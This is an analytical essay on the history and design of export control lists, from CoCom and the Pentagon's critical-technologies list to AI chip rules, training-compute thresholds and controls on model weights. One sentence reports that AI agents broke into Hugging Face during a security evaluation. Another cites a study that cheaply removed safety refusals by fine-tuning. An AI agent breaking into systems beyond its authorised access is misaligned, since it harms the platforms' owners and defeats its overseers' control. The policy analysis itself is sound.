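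These are demanding questions, but specialists could answer most of them for a particular machine by examining it and its market. However, the groups tended to dissolve once a review ended. Reviews were several years apart, and the specialists presumably had other jobs to return to. The United States then had to reassemble its experts for the next review, and sometimes took a long time to produce its positions. The delay affected every member, because the list could not change without American consent.

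### Exceptions between reviews

Between reviews, a member could ask CoCom for an exception, a one-time permission to sell something on the embargo list. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $62 million in 1970 and $214 million in 1977. Inflation explains only a small part of that increase.

Computers accounted for most of the approved exports, growing from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977. The official table gives their 1977 share as 63 percent, but $168 million is 79 percent of the $214 million total, so officials probably calculated the two totals differently. The United States was CoCom's strictest member but also asked for the most exceptions, partly because it was the preferred or only supplier of many of these computers.

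CoCom approved 1,646 exceptions in 1975 and about half as many in 1977, but their total value rose, so the average approved sale more than doubled, to around $250,000. The 1974–75 review may have freed many of the smaller sales from the embargo while leaving the larger computers under it, though CoCom's secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

CoCom rarely refused requests. It turned down 12 of 1,380 in 1974 and 36 of 1,057 in 1976, and none of the requests it refused between 1974 and 1977 came from the United States. These counts make the process look more lenient than it was. In 1976 governments withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million CoCom approved, and some probably withdrew because they expected a refusal. Governments also kept some awkward sales away from the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, it dealt directly with other governments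 at the highest level.

The exceptions may have been needed because the list had fallen behind, so that by the 1970s it covered many machines its authors were willing to sell. A defender could answer that the exceptions were intended to let officials examine each buyer and each use before a large computer was sold to the Eastern bloc. Both are probably true to some extent. But the examination took time, and CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases that needed it. CoCom's rules allowed members 18 days to decide, with extensions, and federal auditors found that some American export control officials did not know the deadlines existed.

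### Unanimity and the overhaul of 1990

CoCom needed unanimity both to add an item to the list and to remove one. This favored keeping items already on the list, because a government that wanted strict controls, as Washington usually did, could keep an obsolete machine under embargo by withholding its consent. Exceptions probably made the rule more tolerable, because a member could get permission for a sale without persuading the others to change the list.

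The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) complained that low-end items had accumulated on the list for this reason. It suggested that CoCom occasionally throw the list away and build a new one. Every item would then need unanimous support to get on, so the same voting rule would keep the list short. The report also proposed that most items drop off automatically after eight years.

By then the members had already begun rebuilding the list. In January 1990, two months after the Berlin Wall opened, President George H. W. Bush ordered a study of the controls. On 2 May the White House (1990) proposed dropping 30 of the 120 categories on CoCom's industrial list and substantially narrowing 13 more. It also asked the allies to replace the whole list by the end of the year with a much shorter "core list", drawn up from scratch around the Pentagon's military priorities. Britain had made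 a similar proposal, and the slogan for the reform was "higher fences around fewer goods".

The White House acknowledged that most goods controlled for Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union had low strategic value. It named computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, which made up a large share of all licence applications. Some of these goods had surely been of low value for years, yet earlier reviews had kept them on the list. It took a political upheaval to remove them, as it had in 1954. The core list was a fresh start, but the National Academies panel called its construction "methodologically ad hoc".

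CoCom closed in 1994, after the bloc it opposed had disappeared. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a looser agreement among about 40 countries that still keeps a list of dual-use items.

### The know-how list

Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, adopted much of the Bucy report in an interim policy statement of 26 August 1977. He defined a critical technology as one that could contribute significantly to an adversary's military potential, to the detriment of American security. He called for a list of such technologies and told officials to apply the idea to licence applications in the meantime. The fullest account of what followed is Van Atta, Cauley and Gandle's *Integrating the Critical Technologies Approach into the Defense Export Control Process*, a consultants' report to the Pentagon from about 1981.

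Brown's statement differed from the Bucy report on a central point, which methods of transfer to control. The Bucy report recommended that officials concentrate on active transfer, such as joint ventures and licences with extensive teaching. Brown wrote that controls should apply regardless of how the know-how moved, though he told officials to consider how efficient each method was. Van Atta and colleagues thought that a new policy should allow stricter controls on some methods than on others. The Pentagon planned to gather evidence on which methods mattered for each technology, but it did not have this evidence when it wrote the first list.

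Congress gave the list the force of law in the Export Administration Act of 1979 and set a deadline of one year. The list was to cover three kinds of item:

- Arrays of design and manufacturing know-how.
- Keystone equipment for manufacturing, inspection and testing.
- Goods that came with sophisticated know-how for operating, applying or maintaining them.

An item qualified if the target countries did not have it and if exporting it would permit a significant advance in one of their military systems. The Act also required the list to be specific enough to guide licensing decisions and called for it to "become part of" the Commerce Department's control list, but did not specify how. Van Atta and colleagues described several options, including attaching the new list as an appendix and replacing the Commerce list altogether, but the Pentagon had not yet chosen one.

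The Pentagon produced a first version of the know-how list in January 1980 and a second in November 1981. The second was 800 pages long, and everything except the table of contents was classified. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had warned in 1979 that officials reluctant to decontrol anything might write a list as long as the existing ones. In 1983 it reported that some people were calling the Pentagon's list the "Modern Technologies List". It added that part of this reputation might be undeserved, because few people had clearance to read the document.

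Commerce used only a small part of the list in its own licence reviews. Businesses feared that the rest would greatly expand controls, the reverse of what Bucy had promised. The Pentagon also wanted CoCom to adopt the list, but some allied governments still lacked legal power over know-how, and Washington had little reason to expect them to seek it. In 1964 the United States had tried to strictly control technology exports to friendly countries, but it deferred the regulations indefinitely after a great outcry, while leaving them on the books. Van Atta and colleagues thought the allies might agree if Washington first showed that the new approach meant fewer controls on products. OTA saw little chance that CoCom would accept the whole list, though the technical analysis behind it had reportedly helped American negotiators argue individual cases.

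In November 1984 the Pentagon made most of the list public. It conceded in a covering memorandum that secrecy had "hindered the utility and application" of the list and had caused unjustified fears about its scope. According to Halloran's (1984) *New York Times* report, *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*, the first and largest of the list's four parts contained 20 categories of know-how. The others covered keystone equipment, keystone materials such as special coatings for satellites, and technical data that might accompany an otherwise permitted export. The Pentagon withheld the entries on cryptography and nuclear power, and the military reason for listing each item.

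The know-how part listed artificial intelligence technology alongside particle beams and the design of aircraft, ships, submarines and spacecraft. A licensing officer could learn from such headings which fields the Pentagon cared about. But to decide whether a company could teach a particular method to a foreign customer, the officer would need to know which methods within the field were critical, and why.

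### The audits of 2006, 2013 and 2016

The Pentagon maintained the list after the Cold War, spending about $2 million a year on it in the early 2000s. A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, organized groups of experts from government, industry and universities to write the list's 20 sections. The experts were volunteers, and some declined or dropped out because they had other work.

*Defense Technologies* (2006), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not updated nine of the 20 sections since 1996, though its goal was to update all of them every four years. The nine included those on weapons, communications and biological warfare. The groups also had no common definition of "militarily critical". One group's chair defined the term, while others left it to each member's judgement.

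A second set of officials was supposed to check the experts' work. Of the 19 reviewing offices that GAO interviewed, eight lacked the expertise to judge whether a section was complete or accurate, and five received the drafts but never commented. The list's managers did not tell reviewers what had changed since the previous version, and they treated the lack of a reply within 30 days as agreement. The managers told GAO that the process was working well because reviewers seldom had comments.

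The officials Congress had created the list for mostly ignored it. In 1996 the Air Force told its staff not to use it for export decisions and to treat it as a desk reference or dictionary at most. Commerce officials pointed out that it still contained items they had already decided not to control, including some microprocessors. They also thought it was too broad, a complaint GAO had recorded as early as 1982. An Army official objected that the list focused on components and materials and did not name specific systems.

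After this audit the Pentagon tried to repair the list. It doubled the budget to $4 million in 2007, and the following year it shortened the target for updates from four years to two and called for objective criteria for what counted as critical. The working groups updated 15 of the 20 sections in 2009. In 2011, as GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) reports, the Pentagon cut the budget to about $1.5 million, disbanded the groups and stopped routine updates. It took the public version off the internet and posted a warning on the restricted one not to rely on it for decisions about technology. The experts had finished four more sections since 2009, but the Pentagon never published them.

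Commerce and State officials told GAO that the end of updates to the list had not impeded their licensing work. The Defense Technology Security Administration, which represents the Pentagon in export decisions, had instructions to consult the list but preferred its own staff, including 50 engineers, and a network of specialists in the military services, industry and research. It considered these people a better source on fast-moving technologies than any reference work. An official from the list program warned that informal consultation leaves no record for later analysis and cannot ensure that similar cases get similar answers. The objection is reasonable, and exporters trying to predict decisions might well share it.

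Most of the list's users were protecting American secrets rather than licensing exports. Engineers used it to decide which weapon components needed anti-tamper devices, which make captured or exported equipment harder to copy. The Defense Security Service used its categories to track which technologies foreign spies were targeting. Broad descriptions were enough for this, since an analyst only had to sort suspicious approaches by field. When the updates stopped, the service began planning its own reference work.

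By 2015 the Pentagon wanted to end its legal duty to keep the know-how list. Commerce did not support the request, because officials would have had to repeat it every year and it might complicate the renewal of the wider export control law. The duty therefore remained, and so did the Pentagon's instruction that officials use the list. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2016), called the list "ineffective" and found that the department now relied instead on the two main American control lists, for munitions and for dual-use items. Those lists contain some technology entries as well as goods, but the know-how list had begun as a plan to reform them.

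### The 1991 panel's diagnosis

Fifteen years before the first of these audits, the National Academies panel identified five faults in how the United States drew up and reviewed its lists for East-West trade:

1. Nothing limited the number of items that defense and intelligence officials could propose, so they had an incentive to list anything that might conceivably help an adversary.
2. Nothing made those officials reveal which items they cared about most.
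3. Nothing made foreign policy and trade officials reveal how much it would cost to control an item.
4. Nobody had clear authority to balance these interests, and the agencies deadlocked.
5. Officials could not easily adjust the system when international conditions or their leaders' priorities changed.

To address the second fault, the panel suggested giving defense officials a fixed number of points, perhaps 1,000. The officials would sort the candidates into groups of similar items, rank the groups, and divide the points according to how strongly they wanted each group controlled. The existing rules covered both supercomputers and engineering workstations as computers above a certain capability, so a senior official could not tell which worried the Pentagon more. Under the points system, officials could give more to supercomputers only by giving less to something else.

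Outside advisers could meanwhile sort the same groups by how much controlling them would harm trade and diplomacy, and a decision-maker named by the president would weigh the two assessments and decide what to control. The points alone would not shorten a list, since officials could spread them thinly over hundreds of items. The plan depended on the decision-maker, as the panel partly acknowledged when it wrote that consistent political will could make a variety of methods work and that without it even very good ones might bring only marginal improvement. CoCom closed three years later, so there was little chance to test the method on the list the panel designed it for.

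The panel also proposed a test of controllability, because a dangerous item may be one that no government can keep from its targets. For an export control to work, it argued, an item should meet three conditions:

- Only a modest number of suppliers make or sell it, and governments can control what they do.
- Only a modest number of customers use it, and governments can control whether they export it.
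- Officials can trace each item, or sellers cannot easily conceal or disguise it.

American law already required officials to consider foreign availability, but that requirement covers only the first condition. A product made solely in CoCom countries could still leak if a million people owned one. The panel set further conditions for sales in which a government restricts what the buyer does with the item. Users should be few, should work where someone can limit access or identify them, and should have the authority, means and will to keep others out.

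Three classes of item failed the panel's test: mass-market commodities such as personal computers, many kinds of software, and "many kinds of technical know-how".

### The panel against Bucy

This last judgement seems to contradict the Bucy report, which recommended that governments concentrate on know-how because they could withhold it. The panel disagreed with Bucy over whether governments could stop know-how from spreading, but it still thought know-how mattered. Among the exports that might strengthen the Soviet military in the long run, it included joint ventures and technical exchanges that taught large numbers of Soviet citizens to manage manufacturing and research.

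The panel explained why commodities are uncontrollable but gave no separate argument for know-how. It probably had in mind how its three conditions apply to know-how. Everyone who learns a method can pass it on, so each user is also a potential supplier. A method in someone's head cannot be traced, and a photographed document is easy to hide. Know-how that many firms already share, as in much of the chip industry, meets all three conditions poorly.

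Bucy could best reply that a government can control the teaching even if it cannot control the knowledge. Building a turnkey factory takes a contract, a large payment and staff who work abroad for a long time. Few firms can do it, and it is hard to disguise. Such a sale passes the panel's test much more easily than the methods the factory's engineers learn, and the panel's phrase "many kinds" allows for it. The reply is weaker for know-how that can spread without sustained contact, such as through a stolen report.

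The Militarily Critical Technologies List was a poor test of this reply. To police active transfer, an official would need to know who was teaching whom in each deal, for how long and with what support. The Pentagon's experts instead described technologies and the technical parameters at which each became critical. The list's failure is therefore evidence against cataloguing know-how by subject, but weaker evidence against monitoring the small number of transactions in which one firm teaches another how to make something.

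### Listing, politics and money

Lack of money ended the know-how list but does not explain why licensing officials ignored it. The Pentagon stopped the updates when it cut the budget. A better-funded program could have kept its experts together and replaced reviewers who did not understand the drafts, and a modest standing office could have fixed the dispersal of CoCom's review staff. But Commerce, State and private companies already found the list not specific enough in 1982, when it was two years old and the Pentagon was still revising it regularly. The larger budget after 2007 produced more current sections without persuading licensing officials to use the list, although GAO interviewed them again only after the updates had stopped.

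Their complaint that the list was too broad had two meanings. One was that the list covered too many technologies. That was largely a political failure, and the first fault the panel identified describes it well, since defense officials lost nothing by adding an entry. A president could have shortened the list by capping the number of entries.

The other meaning was that the entries were too vague to decide a case, and this problem comes from putting know-how on a list at all. Commerce officials and the Pentagon's anti-tamper staff both told GAO that a more useful version might have to be classified. The anti-tamper staff's reason was that it would have to state the critical parameters more exactly. Yet the Pentagon had published the list in 1984 because secrecy was making it less useful, and exporters cannot follow a list they are not allowed to read. Product lists have much less of this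 problem, because nobody can learn how to build a machine from its published power rating.

Most of the product list's failures, by contrast, were political. CoCom's members could describe items well enough to stop shipments at the border, and they could shorten the list within months when they wanted to, as they did in 1954. But they could not agree to remove obsolete items while relations with the Soviet Union were bad. They also had a technical problem that no change of voting rule would have solved. A description that fit only advanced computers at one review could fit ordinary ones by the next.

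## How fast performance thresholds went out of date

A performance threshold goes out of date because machines improve while the number in the rule stays the same. If performance doubles every D years and officials review their list every R years, a threshold that was right when they set it will be off by a factor of 2^(R/D) at the next review. CoCom reviewed its list about every three years for much of its life. By a common rule of thumb, computer performance doubled every eighteen months, so three years allowed two doublings and a fourfold error. If six years passed between reviews, the error grew to sixteenfold.

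Officials can keep a threshold useful a little longer by setting it above what ordinary machines can do. At that pace, ordinary machines reach a threshold set at ten times their current performance in about five years, and one set at a hundred times in only ten years.

### Computers from 1985 to 2002

CoCom's members agreed on new computer limits in 1984 and applied them from 1 January 1985. The limits were based on a machine's "processing data rate", measured in millions of bits per second. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* (Mann, 1985) reports that a government could license computers rated from 5 to 15 at its own discretion if it reported the sales monthly. Mainframes rated from 28 to 48 went through a 30-day review that favored approval if the buyer seemed proper. Above 48, every member had to consent. The Pentagon called 48 a "red line", but Commerce officials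 insisted that CoCom had rejected that idea and that the figure only prompted closer scrutiny.

The accord also relied on terms such as "ruggedized" (built for harsh conditions) and "embedded" (built into other equipment), which one Commerce official said had "definitions in words, not in numbers". The official worried that the exemption for embedded computers might cover nothing, because industry did not build machines the way the definition assumed. Criteria defined in words can therefore fail to match the market even when they are new.

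Ordinary office computers stayed under export control for years. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (Lachica and Browning, 1988) reported that CoCom's members agreed in January 1988 to lift controls on some of the less sophisticated computers. The US government had already indicated that it would let the Soviets buy most 16-bit microcomputers, such as the IBM PC XT. IBM had launched the XT in 1983, and by 1988 shops were selling its 32-bit successors.

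By the 1990s officials were using a different unit, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) compares the limits for 1993 and 1994 with machines on the market.

| Date | Licence limit in MTOPS | Machines near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Until September 1993 | 12.5 (US, most destinations) | A Pentium PC exceeded it |
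| September 1993 | 194 (US) | Commerce expected new workstations to rate 50 to 194 |
| Early 1994 | 260 (CoCom) | A Sun server exceeded it |
| End of March 1994 | 1,000 (US, former CoCom targets); 500 for countries of nuclear concern | The Cray X-MP, an early-1980s supercomputer, rated about 235 |

Intel launched the Pentium in March 1993, so a mass-market PC passed the 12.5 limit about six months before the government raised it. In 1992, a Commerce Department study had already found machines above the limit on sale from suppliers in Brazil, China, Hong Kong, India, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, none of which belonged to CoCom. The new limit of 194 left almost no margin, because it was at the top of the range Commerce expected from the next workstations.

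From September 1993 to the end of March 1994, the American limit for former CoCom targets rose 80-fold. At one doubling every eighteen months, that is more than nine years of progress. The end of the Cold War explains part of the jump, since officials were less worried about the buyers. But the Defense Department, usually the stricter agency, agreed with Commerce in autumn 1993 that the existing thresholds were unrealistically low.

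The US government doubled its performance limit on computer exports about once a year on average over the eight years from March 1994. In January 1996 the Clinton administration set the limit for Russia, China and similar destinations at 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. By autumn 1999 Apple was running a television advertisement boasting that the government had classified its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as a weapon. The government raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 and to 190,000 in early 2002.

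Limiting the performance of each machine had another weakness, which more frequent reviews would not have fixed. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a buyer could use easily obtained hardware and software to connect personal computers and workstations into a system that outperformed any one of them. Some weapon simulations could not be run this way because they needed a single processor with direct access to a large memory.

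### Chips designed to fall below the line

The American controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022. BIS required a licence to send China any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The processing score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip handles. Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, met both thresholds.

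A month later Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same to its newer H100 and sold the result as the H800. Neither redesign needed a licence, though both kept the full processing power of the originals. BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to stop firms from avoiding the rule by splitting a large chip into several smaller ones.

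The amended rule covered the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold to gamers. Nvidia had a slightly slower version of the RTX 4090 ready for China by the end of December. Within weeks of the amendment, news reports described a new data centre chip, the H20. Its processing score was 2,368, below the rule's 2,400 threshold for chips of its density.

The H20 was much weaker than the H100 at raw calculation but had faster memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model. BIS had chosen a measure that suited training better than use. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, then said in July that it would grant licences. In January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case review to chips scoring up to 21,000, with a cap on memory speed. This made the H200 eligible for review, though its score of about 15,800 was more than three times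 the 2022 threshold. The change reflected a new trade policy more than new technical findings about chips.

The formula 2^(R/D) explains little of this. Earlier computers crossed their limits because the whole industry was getting faster, whereas Nvidia designed products to fall just below a published number. The outcome then depends on whether a company can redesign a chip faster than officials can amend a rule. Nvidia was offering the A800 within a month, though it had received a warning letter in August 2022. BIS took a year to respond to the A800. A precise threshold is easy for exporters to follow, but it also shows chip designers how much performance they can offer without crossing it.

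Chinese companies could also rent controlled chips in other countries without importing any. BIS (2026) said its November 2026 rule was meant to stop such remote arrangements from circumventing the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Computing power is significant when the chips' combined score exceeds 12,000,000. The rule took effect on 19 November and gave data centres already serving such customers above that threshold 90 days to obtain a licence.

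BIS also anticipated that operators might evade the limit by connecting smaller machines, so the limit applies across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot buy chips for one customer and freely switch them to a Chinese one. The rule separately extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS feared that chips would be diverted through these countries.

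It takes 2,500 chips that each score 4,800 to reach the combined limit, but only about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the B200s that Nvidia introduced in 2024. As chips improve, smaller and smaller installations will reach the limit. The old computer limits aged in the same way, and 2^(R/D) describes this ageing.

### Training compute and the line at 10^26

Regulators have mostly set thresholds for AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. By public estimates, no model had reached that level at the time. BIS used the same figure in its January 2025 rule on model weights, which it rescinded in November 2026, and California used it in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI developers.

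On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The same day, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule using only this threshold could miss capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

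The line failed because developers learned to get more from each operation. If training efficiency improves g-fold a year, a capability that once took C operations takes C/g^t operations after t years. Researchers have estimated g several times:

- Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took a fixed level of accuracy at classifying images and found that the operations needed to reach it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year.
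- For language models from 2012 to 2023, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a halving of the required compute about every eight months, or roughly threefold a year.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one scale of capability and estimated about sixfold a year.

These figures do not prove that progress has sped up, because each study measured something different. They do show how uncertain g is. Starting from 10^26 operations, the two higher estimates give:

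| Years after the line was set | Operations needed if g = 3 | Operations needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

A little over three years passed between Biden's order and Kaplan's disclosure. If 10^26 operations was the right capability threshold in October 2023, a developer using the best methods of December 2026 could reach the same capability with a thirtieth of that compute at the slower rate, and less than a two-hundredth at the faster one.

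Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold yearly efficiency gains, this would cut the cost of reaching a given capability almost fourfold each year. The paper calculates that with the efficiency gains alone, a run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. It concludes that monitors would have to cover more and more computing over time, or cover a wide range of it from the start.

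The same trend could weaken the November 2026 rule on remote access. Suppose a customer rents computing power exactly at the limit, calculates with 16-bit numbers and gets 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. After two years of efficiency gains, the customer could reach the same capability in about fourteen months if efficiency triples each year, or three and a half months if it rises sixfold each year.

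C/g^t assumes the full efficiency gain at every size of training run, but Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. The lowest figures in the table are therefore probably too low.

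The formula also assumes that the developer knows the best methods. A laboratory that keeps its techniques secret can train powerful models below the compute threshold while its rivals still need far more compute. How fast the threshold goes out of date for those rivals therefore depends partly on how fast know-how spreads, so anyone who wants to rely on the threshold has a reason to care about techniques too.

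How much the disclosure damages the 10^26 line is open to dispute. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute, and noted that the figure included the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" left room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods might cut this about threefold, which would still put an equivalent model at roughly 10^26. Even if this guess is right, such a model would have no margin above the line, and another year of progress would put it well below.

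### Too strict and too lenient

Outdated computer limits were usually too strict. They covered office machines that foreign shops already sold, and raising the limit to 194 MTOPS was expected to free about $30 billion of American computer exports a year from licensing. Such errors are easy to notice because exporters complain about them. Lachica and Browning cited a National Academy of Sciences estimate that the complexity of export controls might be costing American companies up to $11 billion a year in lost sales.

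An outdated training threshold is too lenient, because capable models fall below it. Nobody loses a sale as a result, and a developer whose model escapes regulation has little reason to tell the regulator. Outsiders may not know either, since laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic, however, has proposed since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers be lowered to 10^25. McCandlish said that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This claim partly promotes Anthropic's engineering, but the company is also asking for a rule that would cover more of its own products.

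Older computers still posed some risk. The Office of Technology Assessment said that high-performance computers had never been essential for designing fairly sophisticated nuclear weapons, but that they did help. According to a 1986 Energy Department report, computation cut the number of high-explosive tests from 180 for a 1955 weapon to fewer than five for a modern one. A Cray X-MP was just as useful to a weapon designer in 1994 as it had been in 1984. Officials raised the limits partly because computers of that power were becoming too common to control.

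Officials should update thresholds differently depending on whether the aim is advantage or safety. To preserve a lead, they should let the threshold rise with the frontier, because last decade's machines no longer give a rival much advantage. If they want to prevent a particular harm, they need to keep the threshold at the capability that makes the harm possible, however common that capability becomes. With a training-compute threshold, they would have to lower the limit every year to do this.

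### Automatic removal, indexing and capability tests

The 1991 National Academies panel proposed dropping items from CoCom's control list after eight years because it estimated that the West's technological lead over the Soviet Union had, on average, lasted no longer than that. Manufacturers would report to a public database whenever they shipped a product that set a new record on any measure CoCom used. Eight years after the first commercial shipment, everything at that level of performance would come off the list automatically. Members could keep an item on the list for up to eight more years, but only by a unanimous vote before the end of the seventh year.

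The plan would have suited computers well. With performance doubling every eighteen months, an eight-year delay keeps the limit about 40 times below the best product on the market and raises it without negotiation. Cray delivered its first X-MP in 1983, so under the eight-year rule computers of about 235 MTOPS would have come off the list in 1991 unless every member had voted to keep them. In 1993, the actual American limit for most destinations was still 12.5 MTOPS, almost 19 times lower. Manufacturers would also have had a reason to report promptly, since the eight years would have begun with each report.

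Automatic removal is wrong for a limit on training compute meant to prevent harm, because it would end control over a capability just as more people could afford it. The eight-year period also came from the Soviet Union's record, so even a government that only wanted to preserve its lead would have to re-estimate it for a different rival.

The panel also suggested indexing a threshold so that it rises as the performance of the whole class improves. BIS's 2025 weights rule did something similar by exempting closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. A safety threshold would have to fall instead, from C to C/g^t after t years, and officials would have to choose the annual rate of gain, g. If they assumed threefold gains and the true rate was sixfold, the threshold would be too high by a factor of two after one year and eight after three. Annual reviews would limit the error, since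 a threshold that was right at one review would be off by at most a factor of g at the next. But not every government manages annual reviews. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, found that officials updated some control lists yearly and left others unchanged for many years.

A falling threshold eventually covers too many people to police. At sixfold annual gains, five years would bring 10^26 operations down to 1.3 × 10^22, which one server with eight H100 chips could perform in about seven weeks at 40 percent of its theoretical speed. Even if Davidson's point about small training runs makes the real figure ten times higher, the work would take a little over a year. The 1991 panel treated an item as an uncontrollable commodity once it had large sales, a price the public could afford, many civilian uses and many places to buy it. For computers, it suggested counting a million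 units produced worldwide as large sales. Training compute could meet that description within a few years of a capability first appearing, and then no threshold would make the control work.

The alternative is to set thresholds by what a model can do. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, for example, does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient. McCandlish argued that rules should consider capability and the pace of AI-accelerated research as well as the size of a single training run. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The laboratories would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss had drawbacks as a basis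 for limits. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in capability.

Capability tests also need maintenance. Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them. Combining many tests on one scale helps, but someone has to keep adding harder ones. Progress can also outpace the schedule for building safeguards. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its combined index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years measured as in the two before. Officials who had planned on the earlier pace would have had about half the time they expected before a model reached a given score.

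A developer also has to train a model before anyone can test it, by which point a thief may already have something to steal. An official can estimate the operations in a planned run from the number of chips and the length of the run, but cannot know the resulting capabilities in advance. A low compute threshold is therefore still useful as a first filter, with test results determining which models face serious restrictions. If the filter catches a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary test, which does far less harm than an unnecessary ban. Officials would still have to keep lowering the threshold. Anthropic proposed a tenfold reduction, which efficiency gains would offset in about 25 months at the threefold rate and about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

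## Model weights as the target

An official who uses a compute threshold to identify the most capable models still has to decide what to restrict. The most direct choice is the weights file, since the purpose of a training run is to produce it.

### Costly to make, cheap to copy

The precision grinders that the Soviet Union bought in the 1970s were expensive, and a second grinder cost about as much to build as the first. With model weights, nearly all the cost is in producing the first copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released in July 2026. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over three hours.

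Anyone who obtains a model's weights gets its capability almost at once. A Soviet buyer of a chip factory's equipment still had to learn to run the factory, whereas someone with stolen weights needs only engineers who can operate ordinary AI servers, and there are plenty of them. Lawyers at the firm Sidley, quoted in Today's General Counsel's *Understanding New Export Controls on Advanced Computer Components and AI Model Weights* (2025), pointed out that a model's output is meaningless without its weights, and thought this was why BIS chose to control them.

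The holder can also change the model by training it further, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, spent less than $200 to remove most of the refusals that Meta had trained into one of its open-weight models. A frontier model would cost more to alter, but its developer would have no control over the copy. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company protects Fable 5 partly by monitoring its use and by keeping customers' data for 30 days, so that it can find and stop attacks. Neither measure works on a copy running on someone else's machines.

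Running the copy does take chips. A 1.4-terabyte file fills the memory of 18 H100s before counting the working space the model needs, so the holder needs about three eight-chip servers, which a criminal group could rent. A state that wanted to run thousands of copies around the clock would need a data centre. Chip controls can therefore limit how much a thief does with stolen weights, but they will hardly stop a small group from running the model. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented computing, gave running advanced models, alongside training them, as a reason for its limits.

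### What the 2025 rule controlled

BIS's January 2025 framework, commonly called the *AI Diffusion Rule*, introduced the first American control on model weights. It put them under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. BIS therefore listed weights, an artifact, in the same category as know-how.

The export control entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights anywhere, but large exceptions made the rule much less strict for allies.

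| Recipient | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Company based in the United States or one of 18 partners, with the weights stored outside China and other arms-embargoed countries | No licence, if the storage met security conditions |
| Company based anywhere else | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Permanent employee of a company from the first group, of any nationality | No licence for sharing the weights inside the country |
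| Customer using a model remotely | No restriction |

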